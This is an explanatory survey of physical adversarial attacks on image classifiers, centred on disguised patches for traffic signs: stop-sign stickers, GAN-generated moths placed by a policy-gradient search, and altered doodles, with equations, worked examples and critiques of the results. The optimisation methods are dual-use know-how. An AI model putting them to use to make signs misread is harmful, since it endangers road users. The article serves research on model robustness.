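# Natural-looking adversarial patches and sounds, and what they mean for autonomous driving

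## Adversarial examples, patches and the idea of a disguise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake while a person still interprets it correctly. The alteration, called a perturbation, is imperceptible in the best-known cases and in most of the early research. In a disguised attack, people can see or hear the perturbation but take it for something ordinary, such as an insect on a stop sign or birdsong behind a spoken command. Much of the work concerns road signs, because an attacker with no access to a car's computer can still alter a sign that the car's camera will read, and drivers are used to seeing stickers and graffiti on signs.

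### Finding a perturbation

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture, computes a probability for every label it knows and reports the most probable one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a search over pixel values could push a classifier to a wrong label through changes too small to see, and gave the resulting images the name "adversarial examples". Let *x* be a picture of a stop sign, *f* the target model (the one the attacker wants to fool) and *y\** the label the attacker wants, say "speed limit 80". The attacker looks for the perturbation *v* that solves

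$$\min_{v}\; L_f(x+v,\,y^*) + \lambda\,\lVert v\rVert$$

The first term, the loss, measures how far the model is from labeling the picture *y\**. The second is the size of the perturbation, and λ sets how heavily that size is penalized. If λ is zero, the search could repaint the stop sign as a speed limit sign. If λ is very large, the best perturbation is none at all. At some values in between, the search finds pictures that still look like *x* but that the model labels *y\**. Many later attacks replace the penalty with a hard limit, allowing any *v* whose size is below some number ε. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

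"Size" can mean several things. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three measures in common use, all of them norms. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. Take a picture of four grey pixels, each with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two ways of altering it:

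| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| +0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Changing several pixels by at most 0.1 each can produce the same L2 distance as changing one pixel by more than 0.1. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows only the first change, because it caps how much any pixel can change. An L0 limit of one pixel allows only the second, because it caps how many pixels can change. Carlini and Wagner note that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. For example, a fly on a sign is a large change in L-infinity, but a passing driver would hardly notice it.

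*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of tiny changes to the way they add up across many inputs. Much of the computation in a neural network is close to linear, multiplying inputs by weights and summing the products. If an attacker shifts each of *n* inputs by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum rises by ε·*m*·*n*, where *m* is the average magnitude of the weights. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so if *m* is 0.01, a shift of 0.007 per input raises the sum by more than 10. In the paper's demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a shift of that size changed the label. It corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

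To choose the direction of each shift, the attacker needs the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of slightly brightening each pixel. Computing it directly requires access to the model's internals. An attack with that access is a white-box attack, and one without it is a black-box attack. Transfer often makes black-box attacks possible, because an adversarial example made for one model tends to fool others, even models with a different architecture or different training pictures. Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker who can only query a closed system can train a substitute, or surrogate model, on its answers, then attack the surrogate and use the result against the original system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also distinguishes white-box from black-box attacks in its taxonomy, under evasion attacks. White-box success rates describe the best-informed attacker, and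 by themselves they are little evidence of how well an attack would work for someone who can print a patch but has no access to the model's internals.

### From the image file to the street

All of this assumes that the perturbation reaches the model intact. On a real object, it has to be printed and then captured by a camera, which can distort it. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) measured some of this distortion while testing attacks on face recognition. When the attack could alter a whole face in a digital photograph, it succeeded every time with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so imperceptible changes as small as those in the digital attack are unlikely to survive.

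Viewpoint causes further trouble, since a pattern tuned to one exact arrangement of pixels can lose its effect when the camera tilts or moves closer. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the disturbances into the search, a method they named Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker first picks a range *T* of transformations *t* that the object may undergo before the model receives it, such as rotation, rescaling, a change of lighting or camera noise. The search then looks for the altered object *x′* that does best on average over the whole range:

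$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here *d* is the visible difference between the altered and the original object as the camera would record them. At each step, the program draws a new batch of simulated views, computes the gradient through each one and adjusts the pattern in the average direction. This favours patterns that work across the range of views over those that work in only one. If the range is realistic, it will include the real camera's view. The group 3D-printed a turtle with a shell coloured by this method and photographed it 100 times from various angles. An ImageNet classifier (one trained on a large public collection of labelled photographs) labelled 82% of the pictures "rifle", gave 16% some other wrong label and labelled 2% "turtle". A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59%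 of its pictures.

Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to work from a wider range of views, so attacks that must work on the street tend to be visible. As a result, most physical attacks now use patch-like textures instead of noise-like perturbations, according to *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 100 studies. Their standard of naturalness is "perceptible but not conspicuous".

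The adversarial patch takes this to its end. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the limit on size altogether and limited the area instead. Inside its region the patch may set every pixel to any value, and outside it changes nothing. Let *A(p, x, t, l)* stand for the picture that results from transforming patch *p* by *t* (a rotation or rescaling) and pasting it into picture *x* at location *l*. The patch is then the solution of

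$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(y^*\mid A(p,x,t,l))\big]$$

The objective has no term that penalises size. Unlike the turtle's, its average also runs over background pictures, so one patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. An attacker can compute it once and post it online for others to print. In the group's demonstration, a classifier gave a photograph of a banana on a table 97% for "banana"; with the printed patch on the table, it gave 99% for "toaster". Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far worse, so resemblance does not explain the effect. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a scene that may contain several things, so it learns to go by the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. On a phone app that they had not designed the patch for, it worked only when it filled a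 significant part of the picture.

Both ideas are still in use. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adapts the averaging method to driving models that combine camera video with language, where a patch has to keep working from frame to frame. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes physical patches as small and typically printed as posters or stickers, much as Brown's group would have described them.

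A patch made without regard to its surroundings is garish, and Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019) object in *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers* that people would immediately recognise it as artificial. Brown and colleagues had already argued that many systems run with no person checking each input, and that someone who does notice the patch may take it for art. That may hold for a sticker on a table, but it is less convincing for a patch that has to stay on a stop sign for weeks in view of drivers and road crews.

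### Hiding by shape and place

In an early attack, Sharif and colleagues tried to make a visible perturbation inconspicuous by printing it on eyeglasses. It covered only the front of a thick frame, about 6.5% of the face image. The program started with a solid colour and adjusted the frame's colours step by step, shifting the frame by a few pixels and degrees each time so that the attack would still work if the glasses slipped. Further terms in the objective kept neighbouring pixels similar and favoured colours that an inkjet printer could reproduce. A printed frame cost about 22 cents. The face-recognition system identified a 41-year-old man wearing one as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photographs, but identified a colleague as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%, even with a larger frame. These were white-box tests, conducted indoors at a fixed distance from the camera. The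 group's follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), treats requirements such as printability as objectives alongside similarity to the original.

The best-known attack on a road sign came from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017; published at a conference in 2018). They too averaged over views, combining real photographs of signs with synthetic changes, and they added a mask that restricts the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign. To place the mask, they first let the perturbation spread over the whole sign under a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The remaining changes marked the regions where the classifier was weakest. They then placed a mask shaped like graffiti over those regions and ran the search again. They hoped that people, who expect vandalism on street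 signs, would ignore it.

Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier for US signs report "speed limit 45" in all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested, at distances from 5 to 40 feet. Stickers shaped like lettering worked in 66.67% of the stationary tests. In video filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour, the black and white stickers worked in 84.8% of the frames tested (every tenth frame). On a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, stickers worked in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames tested from a moving car. A misreading in the stationary tests counted only if the same classifier had read the clean sign correctly from the same position.

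The conditions favoured the attacker because the group had built both classifiers, had full access to them, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With rougher, partly random crops, the targeted success rate fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. Plain stickers can do some harm without being designed for each sign. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) places simple stickers at the same spot on many different signs.

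In a moving car, traffic sign recognition needs a detector to find a sign before reading it. While a classifier gives one label to one picture, a detector searches the whole scene and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, so an attack can succeed or fail in more ways. In a hiding attack, the detector misses a real sign. In an appearing attack, it reports a sign that is not there. It may also put a correct box around a sign but give it the wrong label, which is the detector version of the stop-sign attack. Brown and colleagues expected their patch to work only as an appearing attack on a detector, which would report a toaster but detect the rest of the scene as usual.

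Fooling a classifier therefore does not show that an attack would fool a car. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that another team tried the stop-sign stickers on the best detectors of the time and did not fool them. The sticker group followed up with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), in which an improved version of their method fooled a detector named YOLO. A retest on production cars came only years later.

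### Choosing what the perturbation depicts

The eyeglasses were disguised only by their shape. A pair of glasses looks ordinary, but an optimiser generated the pattern on the frame, and Yakura and colleagues point out that this limits the method to settings where a strange pattern is acceptable. The stop-sign stickers were also disguised by their location, since people deface stop signs anyway. In both cases, a person who looked closely would have seen blotches that depict nothing.

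Yakura and colleagues proposed controlling the content of the perturbation so that it imitates a particular kind of object or sound that belongs in the setting, and they tried this with moths on a stop sign. The size of the change then hardly matters, since the disguise relies on people recognising the object or sound and thinking no more of it. Brown and colleagues had come close to this two years earlier, when they trained a patch in the outline of a peace sign and kept its colours near a tie-dye pattern. The patch kept much of its effectiveness, but it had to stay close to one fixed picture. A search over all plausible moths has far more options, but it needs a way to tell which pictures are plausible moths.

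Generators supply that. A generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into images or sounds resembling a reference collection. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, it learns by competing with a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives a mixture of real examples *r* and generated ones and estimates for each the probability that it is real. The generator *G* receives random numbers *z* and tries to produce images that the discriminator *D* accepts:

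$$\min_{G}\,\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log D(r)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Training alternates between the generator and the discriminator. As the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes, the generator has to produce images closer to those in the real collection. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and each choice of *z* gives a new image of the kind the generator learned to make. The space of possible values of *z* is called the latent space. An attacker can search it much as the earlier methods search pixel values, except that nearly every point in it produces a recognizable image.

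Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used such a search to make entire images. They trained a GAN that takes a label as well as random numbers, set the label to a digit such as 3, and searched the latent space until the target model classified the generated image as something else. Five crowd workers then judged each image, and an attack counted only if the majority still saw the intended digit. One of the classifiers had a mathematical guarantee against perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, yet 88.8% of the generated digits passed the human check and were misclassified by it. This didn't violate the guarantee, which covered only small changes to existing pictures, because the generated pictures were new. Applied to the road, their approach would mean making a new stop sign with an unusual font or size. A disguised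 attack adds a small object to an existing sign, which is much easier to carry out.

Diffusion models are the newer kind of generator. In training, a program mixes random noise into real images, in amounts ranging from a trace to complete static, and the network learns to predict the noise in each. To make a new image, the program starts from pure static, removes part of the predicted noise and repeats, often for dozens of steps, until a clean picture remains. Many of these models also receive a caption with each training image, so a written phrase can later steer every step. An attacker can use the phrase to describe the disguise and, at each step, nudge the unfinished picture towards the label they want.

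## A generated moth on a stop sign

Yakura and colleagues made their moths with a GAN. Song and colleagues had searched the latent space of a finished generator, but Yakura and colleagues kept training theirs during the attack, so that it increasingly produced moths that one particular classifier misreads. A separate search found where in the picture to put them. The paper came out in 2019 and appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2020. All of its image tests were digital, with a program pasting each moth into a picture file and passing the result to the classifier.

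### An objective with three parts

The method builds on an earlier attack by Xiao and colleagues, who trained a GAN to alter a whole picture while a discriminator compared the altered picture with real ones. Yakura and colleagues objected that this is the wrong kind of naturalness for a road sign. Signs stand outdoors, where insects settle on them, so an insect on an otherwise untouched sign looks more natural than a sign with changes all over it. They therefore gave the discriminator only the patch to judge, and photographs of moths to compare it with. In the notation used above for GANs and patches, the objective is

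$$\min_{G}\,\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log D(r)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{z,t,l}\big[L_f(A(G(z),x,t,l),\,y^*)\big]$$

The real examples *r* are now photographs of moths, and the patch that *A* pastes into the picture *x* is the generated moth *G(z)*.

The first two terms are the usual contest between generator and discriminator. The photographs enter through the first term and determine the disguise, so an attacker could make beetles instead by changing only the photographs. The second term rewards the generator for moths that the discriminator accepts, and the third rewards it for moths that push the target model, which stays fixed, towards *y\**.

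The weight α sets the balance between looking like a moth and fooling the model. With α at zero, the system is an ordinary moth generator. With α very high, the discriminator would have little influence, and the output would probably look like the garish patch of Brown and colleagues, with whatever colours best fool the model.

This objective uses a single picture, *x*, whereas Brown's averages over background pictures. A moth made for one photograph of a stop sign is therefore not trained to work on another photograph of the same sign. Each new combination of picture and target label needs its own training run.

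The third term also makes this a white-box attack, because the program uses the target model's gradients to determine how to recolour a wing. It backpropagates the loss through the target model to the patch's pixels, then through the generator to its weights.

The group used WGAN-GP, a GAN variant designed for steadier training, and a dataset of photographs of moths from Costa Rica. They first trained the GAN without the third term, then checked that it produced moth-like images before starting the attack.

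### Why position needs its own search

Yakura and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where the moths go. The simpler one, which they call the patch-based method, follows Brown and colleagues in placing the moths at random, so that training favours moths that work anywhere in the picture. Yakura's team expected this to be difficult because the training has to adjust a whole network whose output must pass for a moth, whereas Brown's search could set each pixel of the patch directly. Requiring the moths to work anywhere in the picture makes the training harder still.

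Their alternative starts from the observation that image classifiers often rely on local detail, so each picture should have a spot where a moth disrupts classification most. A moth that only has to fool the classifier from there should be easier to find. The obvious way to look for that spot is to adjust the moth's position by following the gradient, just as one would adjust pixel brightness.

This fails because a picture is a grid of pixels. Suppose the program shifts a moth from column 100.2 to column 100.3. Both values round to column 100, so the moth covers the same pixels, the classifier returns the same probabilities and the measured slope is zero. As the moth moves, the loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps only when the moth reaches a new pixel. Yakura and colleagues considered a common workaround, which describes the placement as a continuous geometric transformation, but rejected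 it on the grounds that its gradient is also almost zero. Even with a usable slope, they would have learned only how the loss changes when the moth moves by a pixel or so, and the best spot may be a hundred pixels away.

They turned instead to parameter-exploring policy gradients (PEPG), a trial-and-error method from robotics. *Parameter-exploring Policy Gradients* (Sehnke, Osendorfer and colleagues, 2010), which abbreviates the name as PGPE, used the method to train controllers for simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a two-legged robot upright while random forces push it. The method tries different controller settings and scores the results, without computing how the score depends on each setting. *Exploring Parameter Space in Reinforcement Learning* (Rückstieß, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) explains that this kind of search needs only the score of each attempt,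 so the function that produces the scores can be jagged, partly random or discontinuous, like a staircase.

PEPG does not adjust the position itself. It keeps a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over positions, with a mean μ and a spread σ, and improves that distribution. The moth's placement comes down to a column, a row and an angle, so there are three means and three spreads to learn. Take one of these numbers and call it *l*. Let *R(l)* be the reward for a moth placed at *l*, which here is the loss with its sign reversed. The aim is to raise the average reward over positions drawn from the Gaussian, and the slope of that average with respect to the mean is

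$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(l)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(l)\,\frac{l-\mu}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

This follows because the derivative of a probability density *p* with respect to μ equals *p* times the derivative of log *p*, which for a Gaussian is (*l* − μ)/σ². The reward appears on the right side only as a multiplier, so its derivative isn't needed. All the smoothness comes from the Gaussian, whose density changes gradually as μ moves even though the loss changes in steps. If positions to the right of the mean have higher rewards than positions to the left, the mean should move right. A similar formula for the spread has the factor ((*l* − μ)² − σ²)/σ³, which is positive for positions more than one standard deviation from the mean. The spread therefore grows when distant positions have higher rewards than usual, and shrinks when nearby ones do.

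An estimate from a handful of random positions is noisy. Sehnke and colleagues reduce the noise by drawing positions in mirrored pairs, one on each side of the mean, and comparing the two to see which direction to move. In a test on steering a simulated ship, learning was fastest with mirrored pairs, slower with single draws, and slowest with pairs of unrelated draws, so the benefit came from the symmetry, not from doubling the samples. A further refinement divides each step by the gap between the rewards and the best possible reward, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the step size. Yakura and colleagues used both the mirrored pairs and this scaling.

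The tutorial *visual evolution strategies* (2017) contrasts PEPG with simpler methods that keep the best attempts and discard the rest. PEPG also uses the bad attempts, to move the mean away from places that do not work. The tutorial also warns that trial-and-error methods like these do far worse than gradient-based ones on many problems where a good gradient is available. That is a fair argument for using the gradient to shape the moth's thousands of pixels and PEPG only to place it, as the moth attack does.

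### One update by hand

Take only the horizontal position, and let zero be the lowest possible loss. The program draws an offset δ and pastes one moth at μ + δ and another at μ − δ. Write ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ for the two losses, *B* for the average loss so far, and η for the step sizes. The update rules of Sehnke and colleagues then become

$$\Delta\mu = \eta_\mu\,\delta\,\frac{\ell_- - \ell_+}{\ell_+ + \ell_-}\qquad\qquad \Delta\sigma = \frac{\eta_\sigma}{B}\left(B-\frac{\ell_+ + \ell_-}{2}\right)\frac{\delta^2-\sigma^2}{\sigma}$$

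Suppose the mean is at column 100, the spread is 20 columns and the offset comes out as 30. The moth at column 130 gives a loss of 1, the moth at column 70 gives a loss of 4, and the average loss so far is 5. With the step sizes that Sehnke and colleagues used in their experiments, 0.2 for the mean and 0.1 for the spread, the update is

$$\Delta\mu = 0.2\times 30\times\frac{4-1}{1+4} = 3.6\qquad\qquad \Delta\sigma = \frac{0.1}{5}\times(5-2.5)\times\frac{900-400}{20} = 1.25$$

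The mean moves to column 103.6, towards the better of the two moths. The spread grows to 21.25 because the two moths together did better than average and lay more than one standard deviation from the mean, which favours searching a wider area. If the same two losses had come from an offset of 10, the mean would have moved by only 1.2 columns and the spread would have shrunk to 19.25. Over many updates, the Gaussian moves towards a part of the picture where the moths work well, then narrows around it.

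In the attack, this update is the last step of a loop that also trains the two networks. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of moth photographs and a batch of generated moths, and updates the discriminator to tell them apart better.
2. It generates a fresh batch of moths, draws a position and a rotation for each from the Gaussian, and pastes each moth into its own copy of the picture.
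3. The target model classifies the copies, and the program records the loss for each one.
4. The program updates the generator, using both the discriminator's ratings and the losses.
5. It updates the mean and spread of the Gaussian, using the same losses.

The loop ends when the program has collected enough moths labeled *y\** by the target model. Because steps 4 and 5 use the same losses, the moths adapt to the part of the picture where they are placed, while the Gaussian moves to where the current moths work best.

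Steps 1 and 4 of the printed algorithm both refer to the "discriminator", in the 2019 text and in the version that Yakura and colleagues published at AAAI. Step 4 should refer to the "generator", since the discriminator has no influence on the target model's loss. The printed algorithm also draws the positions independently and leaves out the mirrored pairs that the text describes. The group's public code repository, *adversarial examples with bugs*, has one implementation for images and another for sounds.

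### Tests on stop signs and on ImageNet

For the road-sign test, Yakura and colleagues used the classifier, stop-sign pictures and target label, "Speed Limit 80", from Eykholt and colleagues. The classifier was trained on German signs and has a reported accuracy of 95.7%. The pictures measured 256 by 256 pixels, and the moth patches were squares with sides of 32, 64 or 128 pixels.

At 32 pixels, the program produced no working moths in 20,000 iterations. At 128 pixels, PEPG collected 100 working moths in 753 iterations, or about six minutes. Random placement took 5,340 iterations and about an hour to collect the same number. The paper's text gives timings only for the largest patch.

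A broader test targeted Inception-V3, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet. The test used the first 50 tasks from a 2017 competition on adversarial examples. Each task pairs a picture with a wrong label that the attack must make the classifier output. The program had 50,000 iterations per task to find 100 working moths. At 32 pixels, PEPG succeeded in five of the 50 tasks and random placement in none. At 128 pixels, PEPG succeeded in 49 and found 91 moths in the other.

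The 32-pixel moths sometimes worked on ImageNet but never on the stop sign, even though the ImageNet pictures were larger, at 299 by 299 pixels. One reason may be that the ImageNet runs had two and a half times as many iterations. They also covered 50 pictures, and with a success rate of one task in ten, an attack on any one picture was likely to fail.

These figures measure how quickly an attacker can gather working moths, not how reliably any one moth works. The program makes a new batch at every iteration and keeps the moths that succeed. A task could therefore pass the ImageNet test even if only one in 500 generated moths worked, or even fewer with large batches. A low success rate hardly matters to an attacker who can run the target model freely, because one working moth is enough. It matters more to an attacker who plans to print the moth, because if a patch barely fools the model in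 a clean digital file, a smudge or a shadow could easily stop it from working.

The comparison between learned placement and placement all over the picture supports the idea that concentrating on one area helps, but it does not show that PEPG is a particularly good way to find that area. To show that, the group would have had to compare PEPG with something like fixing the moth over the middle of the sign, or trying a dozen spots and keeping the best. Yakura and colleagues describe the theoretical basis for using PEPG here as still unclear.

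### Moving the moth

A moth trained for one area of a picture should be less effective elsewhere. To measure this, the group moved the moth in each successful ImageNet example to ten random places in the same picture and counted how often the model still gave the target label.

After being moved, moths trained with random placement still worked more often than those trained with PEPG, and they did so in many different parts of the picture. The PEPG moths worked mainly when the new position was close to the old one. Yakura and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which PEPG finds working moths more often, but random placement produces moths that depend less on position. An attacker can paste a moth trained with random placement elsewhere in the picture to get more examples without further training.

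The group calls the success rate after relocation roughly comparable to that of Brown's patch, which they put at about 20% when the patch covered 3% of the picture. (A 64-pixel moth covers 4.6% of an ImageNet picture.) At that rate, about four moves out of five break the attack, so it would be too strong to say that the moth works anywhere. The comparison does suggest that having to look like a moth lowered the patch's success rate only slightly, since Brown's patch could take any colours.

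The trade-off probably matters less for a sticker on a real sign than the relocation test suggests. Once someone has stuck a moth to a sign, it stays in the same place on the sign however the car approaches. The distance, the angle, the light and the way the software crops the sign out of the scene do change, but the test varied none of these. If a moth works in only one spot, the person applying it mainly has to place it carefully. How carefully depends on the size of the spot. To measure this, the group slid the centre of the moth over every pixel of a picture and mapped the model's confidence in the target label at each one. Confidence was high only in a limited area, especially for small moths. Mapping a single moth this way takes close to 90,000 runs of the model, so finding the best spot by brute force would be impractical while the moths are still changing.

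All the PEPG moths for a given picture ended up in similar places. Part of the reason may be that the method uses a Gaussian, which has only one peak and so cannot be centered on two separate areas. The group also compared the moths' locations with maps from Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions of a picture that contributed most to its classification. Moths of all sizes sat near the regions highlighted in the original picture.

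There are two plausible reasons for the moth's position. It covers details that support the correct label, and it puts its own details where the model is most sensitive. Yakura and colleagues do not separate these effects, for instance by placing an ordinary, untrained moth in the same spot. Covering alone might make a classifier lose the correct label, but it would rarely lead to one particular wrong label out of about a thousand, so the moth's own pattern must account for much of the effect. The match with Grad-CAM also suggests that an attacker could take a shortcut by computing such a map first and placing the patch where it is brightest, as some later attacks on traffic signs do.

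### The size of the moth

Yakura and colleagues motivate the attack with the example of a small insect, which they think most drivers would overlook or at least not find strange. The table shows how small their patches were, both as a share of the picture and as a side length on a real stop sign about 75 cm across, assuming that the sign spans the full width of the picture.

| Side of patch | Share of stop-sign picture | Share of ImageNet picture | Side on a real sign |
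|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 1.6% | 1.1% | 9 cm |
| 64 pixels | 6.25% | 4.6% | 19 cm |
| 128 pixels | 25% | 18.3% | 38 cm |

The 32-pixel moth fits the description. It would be believable, about the size of a large hawkmoth, but that size never worked on the stop sign. The fast results, 100 moths in six minutes, came from a patch that covers a quarter of the picture. An octagon fills only about 83% of the square around it, so a patch of that size lying wholly on the sign would cover some 30% of its face. At 38 cm, it would be wider than the wingspan of any living moth. If the sign did not reach the edges of the picture, the patch would be even larger in real life. The moth itself covers somewhat less than its square patch, but even with a reasonable allowance for that, a driver would not overlook it.

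An insect that size might still pass as a sticker or a piece of street art. This disguise differs from the one in the paper's introduction and is much closer to the graffiti-shaped stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. In the published tests, Yakura and colleagues fixed the patch size in advance, and larger moths were consistently easier to make. As a next step, they suggest letting the program choose the size too, with a penalty on large patches, which would at least show how small a working moth can get.

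The group never printed a moth, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had put their stickers on a real sign and filmed it from a moving car. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) had already reported that physical adversarial examples need larger disruptions than digital ones. The larger moths may be large enough, but the moth objective averages only over the moth's position and rotation, not over the changes in distance, lighting and viewing angle that Athalye and colleagues included. The group also tested the moths only on the classifier they had trained them against, so the paper gives no evidence that a moth would also fool the closed system in a car.

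The claim about drivers is also untested. Song and colleagues had crowd workers check their generated digits, and the moth paper itself used human listeners in its birdsong experiment. But nobody measured whether people notice the moth, whether those who do take it for an insect, or whether people can still read a stop sign quickly with a quarter of the picture covered. The discriminator takes the place of a human observer during training, but it scores only how much a patch resembles the moth photographs. Its input doesn't include the sign, so the score can't reflect that the moth is half as wide as the sign.

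## Generated scrawls and edge patches on traffic signs

*Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), presented at AAAI a year before the moths, describes a disguised attack on road signs. Its program, PS-GAN, alters an ordinary doodle until a classifier misreads the sign that carries it. Scrawls are common on street signs in many old cities, so the researchers expected one more to look natural. They took their doodles from QuickDraw, a public collection of 50 million drawings, and their signs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a widely used dataset.

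Each scrawl covered 16 by 16 pixels of a 128-by-128 picture, or about 1.6% of the area. The smallest moth patch covered the same share of its picture and never worked on the stop sign. The scrawl attack was easier, though, because any wrong label counted as a success.

### Altering a doodle

Let *s* be the original doodle, *G(s)* the altered version, *x* a clean picture of a sign with the correct label *y*, and *x̃* the same picture with *G(s)* pasted in. Training looks for

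$$\min_{G}\,\max_{D}\; L_{GAN} + \lambda L_{patch} + \gamma L_{adv}$$

where the three losses are

$$\begin{aligned} L_{GAN} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(s,x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(s,\tilde{x}))\big] \\ L_{patch} &= \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(s)-s\rVert_2 \\ L_{adv} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid\tilde{x})\big] \end{aligned}$$

The GAN loss trains the discriminator to tell clean signs from signs with a pasted scrawl, and the generator to make that difficult. Unlike the moth's discriminator, this one receives the whole sign, not just the patch. But its real examples are clean signs, so the loss favors scrawls that blend into the paint over ones that look like real vandalism.

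The patch loss measures the distance between the altered drawing and the original, which keeps the result close to an ordinary scrawl. The attack loss is the log of the probability that the target model assigns to the correct label. Minimising it pushes that probability towards zero without targeting a particular wrong label.

Liu and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ between 0.002 and 0.005. Each loss has its own scale, so the sizes of these weights don't show which aim matters more. A larger λ keeps the drawing closer to the original, which disguises the patch better but limits how much the generator can change it to strengthen the attack.

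Unlike the moth attack, PS-GAN trains one generator for many signs and doodles, and in some of the group's examples it also worked on categories left out of the training. Once trained, the generator makes a new scrawl in about 0.1 seconds without further access to the target model, while Brown's method takes 61 seconds to make a patch.

### Finding the region the classifier relies on

Yakura and colleagues placed their moths by trial and error, using PEPG. PS-GAN calculates a position from a Grad-CAM map. A convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier, converts a picture into a stack of feature maps. These are coarse grids in which each cell records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a curved stroke, is present in that part of the picture. Let *F*ᵏ be the *k*th feature map, *n* the number of its cells, and *S* the network's score for a label. Grad-CAM computes a weight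 for each map and a heat value *H* for each cell:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial F^k_{ij}}\qquad\qquad H_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\;\sum_k w_k F^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight of pattern *k* is the average effect that strengthening the pattern has on the score. Multiplying each map by its weight, adding the results and replacing negative totals with zero leaves only the places that support the label. Suppose curved strokes have a weight of 0.5 and plain white surfaces a weight of −0.2. A cell with a value of 3 for curved strokes and 1 for white surfaces gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3, while a cell with values of 0 and 4 gets −0.8, which becomes 0. On a speed limit sign, the first cell would probably lie on the digits, and the scrawl would go there.

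Liu and colleagues took the map from VGG16, a standard network they had retrained on the German signs, even when attacking a different network. This suits an attacker who cannot inspect the target model, but it assumes that both networks rely on much the same region.

To check the map, the group fixed the patch at each of 64 positions, retrained the attack there, and loosened the limit on distortion until half the attacks succeeded. The positions that needed the least distortion were in the brightest parts of the map. The group calls the match perfect but gives no measure of the overlap.

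### Ordinary scrawls as a control

The moth paper did not establish how much of the damage came from covering part of the sign. Liu and colleagues tested this by pasting in the original doodles as well as the altered ones. They ran the same comparison on ImageNet pictures of monkeys, dogs, cats and dining tables, with apples, oranges and baseballs as the starting patches.

| Picture | Accuracy on German signs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
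|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| With the original patch | 85.6% | 67.6% |
| With the altered patch | 12.5% | 25.0% |

On the signs, an ordinary scrawl lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and altering the scrawl lowered it by another 73.1. The optimised texture therefore caused nearly all of the loss, whereas later attacks with fallen leaves work without one. The ImageNet result is less clear-cut because the original patches already accounted for about a third of the loss. An orange next to a monkey is itself an object, so the classifier may label the image as an orange, which is not a risk with a doodle on a sign.

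The attack grew stronger as the limit on distortion was loosened, with accuracy on the signs falling from 12.5% at the strictest of four settings to 10.9%, 7.8% and then 1.5%. According to the paper, the loosest setting obviously harmed the scrawl's appearance. But the strictest setting weakened the attack by only 11 percentage points of a possible 84, so the attack kept most of its strength while the scrawl still resembled a doodle.

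Brown's method, which has no such limit, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 4.7%. All five figures match whole numbers of pictures out of 64, the batch size used in training, so each may rest on only 64 pictures. If so, PS-GAN's best result beat Brown's patch by two pictures.

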